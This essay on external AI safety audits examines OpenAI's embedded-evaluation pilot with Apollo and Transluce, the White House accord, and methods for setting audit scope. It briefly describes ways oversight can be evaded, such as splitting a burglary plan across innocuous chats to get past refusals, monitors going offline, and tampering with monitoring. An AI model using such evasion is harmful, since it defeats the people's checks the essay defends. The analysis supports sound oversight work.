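According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's description of the pilot contains the same four claims as Apollo's, almost word for word. So Apollo largely chose the questions, but OpenAI controls much of the evidence for answering them.

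The third claim shows why access matters. It covers every internal use of every model, so one missed attempt would make it false. Suppose models made ten attempts among a million internal sessions, and Apollo could recognise any attempt it saw. If it read a random tenth of the sessions, it would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten (0.9¹⁰), and if it read a random hundredth, about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). Searching for suspicious sessions would improve these odds if OpenAI's monitors flag the right ones. With only selected records, Apollo could truthfully say that it had found no attempts in them, but that is much weaker than the third claim.

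Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's announcement does not mention a similar limit. Both organisations can explain how redactions affected their work.

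OpenAI also limits conversations with staff by approving in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in August, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a log that showed the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office rumours, but it also makes it hard for employees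 to report privately what managers would prefer to keep quiet.

### The promise of employee-level access

Critics judge these terms against a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such assessments would need to be credible. The table compares three of the letter's conditions with the terms the two assessors accepted.

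| Matter | Open letter | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same relevant access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | A handful of models and selected tests | Selected models, checkpoints and records |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one | No general right in its published terms | Approved employees, or others once OpenAI knows |
| Redactions | Only for critical interests, such as security or privacy | Any non-public information, at OpenAI's request | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

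Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did two of his colleagues. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced terms that fall short of the letter on all three counts. Transluce says openly that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research had also called for access equivalent to an employee's. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in companies' decisions.

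Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She values talking to employees because "they tell you what you're missing". Without those conversations, an assessor may never learn what to request, which is a serious problem if its main protection is the right to report refused requests. Nightingale's researchers also thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

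Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired that autumn, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly, and argued that auditors need the same access as employees rather than a contract for a specific job. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but his reading matches Transluce's description of its access.

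OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true of the material OpenAI selected, but according to Von Arx, two of the four assessors cannot ask staff about other systems, as an employee could.

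The assessors argue that accepting OpenAI's terms will let them see things outsiders generally have not seen before. Transluce calls the pilot a first step, and Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. Partial access has produced useful results before. According to NPR, a METR report in November on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development raised concern about how close companies were to automating that work. If all four groups had refused the terms, the public would have learned less, and OpenAI might have chosen less demanding assessors.

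Accepting the limits also carries a risk, because the first agreements may become the standard. OpenAI says it wants to help establish best practices for the industry, and another company could offer the same limits and point out that respected groups had accepted them. The pilot will have been a reasonable first step if OpenAI gives the assessors broader access in the assessment planned for 2027. If it offers the same terms again, the critics will have been right about the promise.

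Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had meanwhile published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles. One principle gives a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The same reasoning may apply to a fault in OpenAI's monitoring, but after a long delay the report would describe a system that no longer exists.

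### The White House accord

When OpenAI announced its assessments, it said that it was living up to the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He found OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible but insisted that the assessments did not fulfil the promise. Both judgements can be correct, because the accord is a weaker commitment that asks for outside assessment but does not require that assessors get the same access as an employee.

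Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on some dates with the White House, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

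Under the voluntary commitments, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

It is easy to check whether a company hired an auditor by the deadline, but this shows only that a contract exists. The companies must also appoint their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor that starts work in early January may have no agreed internal standard to test against. It would then have to choose its own criteria or wait for the company to write them.

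Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what is inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. The same firm might have helped design the controls.

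Hypothetically, one company could hire the consultants who built its monitoring system to spend two weeks checking one public chatbot, while another could give an independent team a year's access to its training runs and internal agents. Both would appear on a list of companies that had hired an external auditor by the 31 December deadline, and the list would not show how the audits differed.

Desai's article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. Her list of missing definitions doesn't depend on that interest, since anyone can check it against the accord. Her remedies need more caution, because requiring minimum qualifications for assessors, and accreditation "where appropriate", would favour firms like hers. She accepts that assessments also need technical evaluators who understand how models behave. Admitting only accredited firms might exclude research groups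 such as Apollo and Transluce, but if no qualifications were required, the consultants who built the monitoring system would be allowed to act as assessors.

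## Methods for exposing or constraining the choice of scope

The White House accord lets a company choose an audit scope that suits it. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to prevent this, or at least to make the choice obvious. An auditor can examine the whole company, state the audit's boundary in writing, or ask whose interests that boundary serves. Separate teams can scope the same system and compare results, or someone other than the company can set the scope.

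### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should judge an AI developer as a whole, even when a particular audit focuses on one model. Otherwise the auditor may make any of the four kinds of abstraction error they describe, and so judge the whole from a part.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *Configuration drift* occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. If the company loosens a filter a week after the audit, or lets the model send email, the audit's findings may no longer hold.

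*Non-compositional safety* means that parts that are each safe can be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse to plan a burglary but answer five innocent-looking questions, in five separate chats, whose answers together form a plan. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. In a *boundary mismatch*, a company protects its public interface well but its stored model weights badly, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

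To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records can reveal what the company did not disclose. If the training runs it disclosed account for only 70% of the computing it used, the auditor can ask about the other 30%. Brundage and colleagues concede that this accounting is technically hard, and that less demanding audits will have to take the company's figures on trust.

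The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an audit could have missed. They rise with both the thoroughness and the coverage of the audit, whereas the Common Criteria levels measure only thoroughness.

| Level | Typical length | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
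| 2, moderate | Months or more | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, the auditor examines one system and relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor also checks that the tested model is the one in use, which rules out some configuration drift. From level 3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest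 level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, so the audits that would best prevent abstraction errors were not yet available.

With a fixed budget, a broader audit is a shallower one. Suppose a company has ten systems, one of them has a serious flaw, and the auditor has 20 weeks. Each week on the flawed system brings a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the auditor examines one randomly chosen system for all 20 weeks, the chance of finding the flaw is about 10%. Two weeks on each system gives a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). But if the auditor needs two weeks to learn how each system works before testing it, an audit of all ten will find nothing, while an audit of one still has about a 10% chance. The best choice is then to examine four systems for five weeks each, which gives about a 20% chance (0.4 × (1 − 0.8³)) but leaves six systems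 unexamined.

Even an audit of a whole company would leave out some harms. Brundage and colleagues exclude structural risks, such as a gradual loss of skills or an economy that can't cope with a power cut because it depends on AI. They prefer risks that auditors can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and the categories covered every entry that involved both frontier AI and very significant harm. But this check was unlikely to reveal a missing structural risk, because people report incidents, and a slow decline in skills may never produce one. They say they do not oppose auditing structural risks, but an auditor who followed their list would not look for them.

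### Stating the boundary

An easier approach is to leave the boundary where it is and write it down. Barrett and colleagues ask for a description of the *system-in-context*, meaning the system and the environment in which it will operate. It is one of four things they think a decision-maker has to understand before deploying an AI system, along with the decision itself, how that decision is framed, and the argument that the system is safe.

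They tried this on RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Writing the description led them to change the plan as well as the paperwork. They withdrew the oversight claim they had adopted from Google DeepMind's safety case, and they questioned whether RobotCorp could remove harmful code in time, partly because some code would already be in robots it had shipped. A boundary drawn around the coding agent would exclude those robots, although they are where someone could get hurt.

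Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to sign a short personal statement that they understand the case well enough to decide, listing what they don't understand and whether it matters. An executive at RobotCorp might write that they can't explain how the base model works but can explain how the company would detect bad code. The researchers devised tests of this understanding but have not yet given them to anyone. So far the evidence for the method comes from this invented company and an analysis of the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It shows that people can apply the method, but not that it leads to better decisions.

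Assurance 2.0, the method they build on, also lets a safety argument state its assumptions about scope. Each step can carry a *sideclaim*, a condition that must hold for the step to work. For example, "we have eliminated hazards A and B" supports "the system is safe" only with the sideclaim that there are no other hazards. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. If the writer states them separately, a reviewer can challenge the list of hazards without disputing the work on any one hazard.

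The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, covers the conditions under which assessors work. It requires them to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and bars payment that depends on the result. Under the standard, assessors should also be free to choose their own measures and criteria for success. A reader who knows who chose the tests can give less weight to a pass on tests the company picked than to a pass on tests the assessor picked.

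Disclosing an audit's scope doesn't force anyone to choose a better one. The Windows 2000 certificate rested on published assumptions, but buyers could still take it to mean that the computer was safe to connect to the internet. Disclosure might even make a narrow scope easier for a company to defend. It also omits any exclusion that its writer didn't think of.

Some of the most important limits may also stay private. Brundage and colleagues accept, in a footnote about audit contracts, that details of an audit's scope would often be unsuitable for publication, although they want the public to know who did the work, when, why and how. The full report would list what the auditor left out, but outsiders would see only a redacted or summarised version. They could therefore learn that an independent team spent six weeks at a company, but not which models the team examined.

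### Asking whose boundary it is

Werner Ulrich developed a method called critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to help people question where others have drawn a boundary. Ulrich (2022) writes that boundaries are partial in two senses, because they take in only part of a situation and because they serve some people better than others. The abstraction errors concern only the first sense. *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich, 2019) gives the example of the word "improvement", which has a clear meaning only once people agree on what they are trying to improve. Software that speeds up hiring is an improvement for an employer, but perhaps not for an applicant it wrongly rejects.

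Critical system heuristics consists of twelve questions, which Ulrich and Reynolds describe as a way to make everyday judgements explicit. IISC's *Be Aware of Boundaries* explains that the questions fall into four groups, about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be. A gap between the two answers points to an unresolved issue, according to BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics*.

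The table applies shortened versions of the questions to a bias audit under New York City's hiring law. The right-hand column lists the answers a rejected applicant might give.

| Question | How things are | How an applicant might say they should be |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: who benefits? | Applicants, and the employer, which may then use the tool | Applicants first |
| Motivation: what is the purpose? | To publish differences between groups | To stop biased selection |
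| Motivation: what counts as success? | A published ratio, however low | A ratio above a set minimum |
| Power: who decides? | The employer decides whether the law covers its tool | The city decides |
| Power: what do they control? | How much of the employer's own data goes in | Nothing that could change the result |
| Power: what is outside their control? | Who applies, and who withholds their sex or race | The choice of auditor as well |
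| Knowledge: who is the expert? | An independent auditor | Also people who have used the tool as applicants |
| Knowledge: which expertise counts? | Calculating selection rates | Also how a disability affects a video interview |
| Knowledge: what guarantees the result? | A public summary and a complaints process | Inspections by the city |
| Legitimacy: who speaks for the people affected? | Nobody within the audit | A representative of applicants |
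| Legitimacy: how can those people object? | By complaining, if they find out how the employer used the score | By seeing how the employer used it |
| Legitimacy: how do people settle different views? | The audit has no stage for this | At a hearing on what counts as fair |

The answers on power show the law's main weakness, which is that an employer can decide it needs no audit. The answers on legitimacy show that an auditor could cover every tool the employer owns, with complete data, and still never hear from an applicant. A search for abstraction errors would probably miss this gap. But researchers had already found most of these gaps by studying the law, so this trial is only weak evidence that the questions would reveal unknown ones.

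Ulrich's questions also don't settle the disagreements they expose. An employer could answer that it should decide whether its tool is covered, because only it knows how its recruiters use the score. Somebody with authority has to resolve that dispute. If the audited company fills in both columns itself, it may well report that everything is as it should be.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

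If scope matters as much as the cases so far suggest, competent teams that each choose their own scope should reach different conclusions about the same system. The European ASSURANCE project tested something close to this between 1998 and 2001, when seven teams from six countries separately analysed the risk from one ammonia storage plant. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, one of the project's aims was to explain why such analyses disagree.

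*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one large tank and about 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. Ships, trucks and a pipeline supplied it. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site once and question the staff. Each team drew up its own list of possible accidents and analysed them with its own methods. The teams also assessed 11 accidents from a common list.

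The teams' lists differed considerably in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and they largely agreed on which were most and least likely. The seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident, and its ranking was very different.

The teams disagreed far more about the size of the risk. One team estimated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas would kill 1% of people at a distance of 570 metres, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. How far a town planner kept houses from the tanks would therefore have depended on which team they relied on. For some accidents, the highest estimate of frequency was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

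The organisers then looked for the causes. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres for one 10-inch pipe. Some treated it as always in use, while one assumed it was used for 20 hours a year. The organisers fixed the length of each pipe at 10 metres, set common figures for hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate. The table shows four of the 11 accidents.

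| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, teams' own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe to or from the ships | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | About 6,800 | 44 |
| Break or disconnection of a truck's unloading arm | About 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | About 150 | About 3,100 |

For the two pipes, nearly all the disagreement had come from what each team chose to count. The unloading arm is less simple. One team had included a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one, and had to guess at these because it had no data. Without that team's estimate, the ratio falls to 40. The spread for the truck's tank grew. Lauridsen and colleagues say most of the estimates ended up within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other, and by their figures this holds for seven of the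 11 accidents.

The teams also defined the accident differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. When the organisers rated the sources of disagreement, they ranked the definition of the accident first, ahead of the failure data and the models of how gas spreads.

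The project probably exaggerates the problem. An analyst working for the plant's owner could have asked how long the pipe was, and the organisers admit that their common list was ambiguous. They also invented a dense population near the plant so that differences would show up. But easier access to the staff would not have settled what counts as a catastrophic rupture. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. A single team's error range may therefore leave out most of the uncertainty that a second team's analysis would reveal.

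Using this method on an AI company would mean paying for two audits. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, two level 1 audits would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million. Brundage and colleagues include several independent teams only at level 4. In a cheaper version, two teams would separately list the systems and hazards they think an audit should cover, then compare lists before testing begins.

The overlap between two teams' lists can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both teams missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. If only five hazards appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and the teams would have found 30 of them. The calculation assumes that the teams work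 independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

Shared blind spots are the main weakness of this method. The organisers gave all seven ASSURANCE teams the same scope, which excluded the rest of the industrial site and any detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. If poor management had been the plant's greatest danger, all seven teams could have missed it and still agreed with one another.

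### How a formula can hide the scope

Some researchers have tried to summarise a safety argument in one number, the confidence a reader should have in its conclusion. In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques and constructed cases in which nine gave implausible results.

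One of Graydon and Holloway's cases concerns a system with 21 hazards, where the evidence is favourable for 20 and strongly unfavourable for one. A published formula gives the argument a score of 0.765 out of 1, which counts as acceptable. They then describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The score falls to 0.079, which is unacceptable. Three of the twelve techniques depended in this way on how the writer had divided up the hazards.

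Another technique had a worse fault for judging scope, because its result barely depended on whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A company with almost no confidence in its own list could therefore still have reported a reassuring figure.

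Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems. Reviewers must accept the argument as logically sound before they calculate anything, so strong evidence against one claim would stop the process. The method also multiplies confidence in the work on the hazards by confidence that the list of hazards is complete, so doubts about the list directly lower the result. If the two figures are 90% and 85%, the result is 76.5%.

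They call the objection about dividing hazards "contrived". In their version, an argument has two parts, with confidence of 95% and 50%, averaging 72.5%. If the writer divides the first part into ten and keeps 95% for each, the average rises to 90.9%. They answer that confidence in each smaller part should be lower, because a tenth of a testing programme is weaker evidence than the whole programme.

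That answer is reasonable for tests but not for hazards, because confidence that engineers have eliminated one particular hazard can't be lower than confidence that they have eliminated all ten. Weights are a better remedy. If the ten parts together keep the original part's half of the total weight, the average stays at 72.5% however finely the writer divides that part. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell who chose them or why. No formula can account for a hazard that nobody listed, either.

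Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. Until a technique passes such tests, a company that publishes a confidence figure should also publish the list of hazards and the weights it used.

### Taking the choice from the company

The methods described so far can all leave the final choice of scope with the company. A legislature could instead write the scope into law, as company law does for group accounts. A regulator could set the scope case by case, or an overseer of auditors could set rules that every audit must follow.

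Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron collapsed. It would develop standards, certify AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw certification from bad ones. Government approval would give its standards legitimacy, and the body could revise them faster than a legislature could. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts.

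The auditor would still make many of the decisions about scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find a problem. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to do so. They note that other industries have had recurring problems when companies choose their own auditors. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited, and at level 3 and above they would require the money to come from another source.

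Having an overseer does not guarantee good audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing in the United States still struggles with conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure. Germany also had an audit regulator, which fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, three years after the company collapsed.

A scope set by someone outside the company can also go out of date. In the 1970s, according to Graydon and Holloway, a British government committee found that detailed workplace safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that lawmaking was so slow that rules were often obsolete before or soon after they took effect. Britain therefore turned to safety cases, which leave the operator to work out the hazards. The freedom AI companies now have to set their own scope thus comes partly from an attempt to fix the problems with rules set by outsiders.

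AI changes faster than most workplaces, so rules about scope can become outdated sooner. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability. After two years, a model as capable as one just over the limit of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. A list of harms can also become outdated. The requirements behind the Windows 2000 certificate dated from 1985, before most computers had an internet connection.

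As a compromise, the law could set a minimum scope that the auditor could extend but the company could not reduce. The minimum could include internal models, test environments and the storage of model weights, which several of the AI audits in earlier sections left out. The law would need to require a separate result for each system, since a company could otherwise hide a bad result in an average. An auditor paid by the hour might extend the scope without good reason, so the overseer would have to hear complaints about cost as well as gaps in scope.

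Even when the law sets the scope, a company could still undermine the audit by withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. They would also provide a fair process for settling disputes. A developer that refused to show an auditor its test environment without such justification could not then receive a clean report on the rest.
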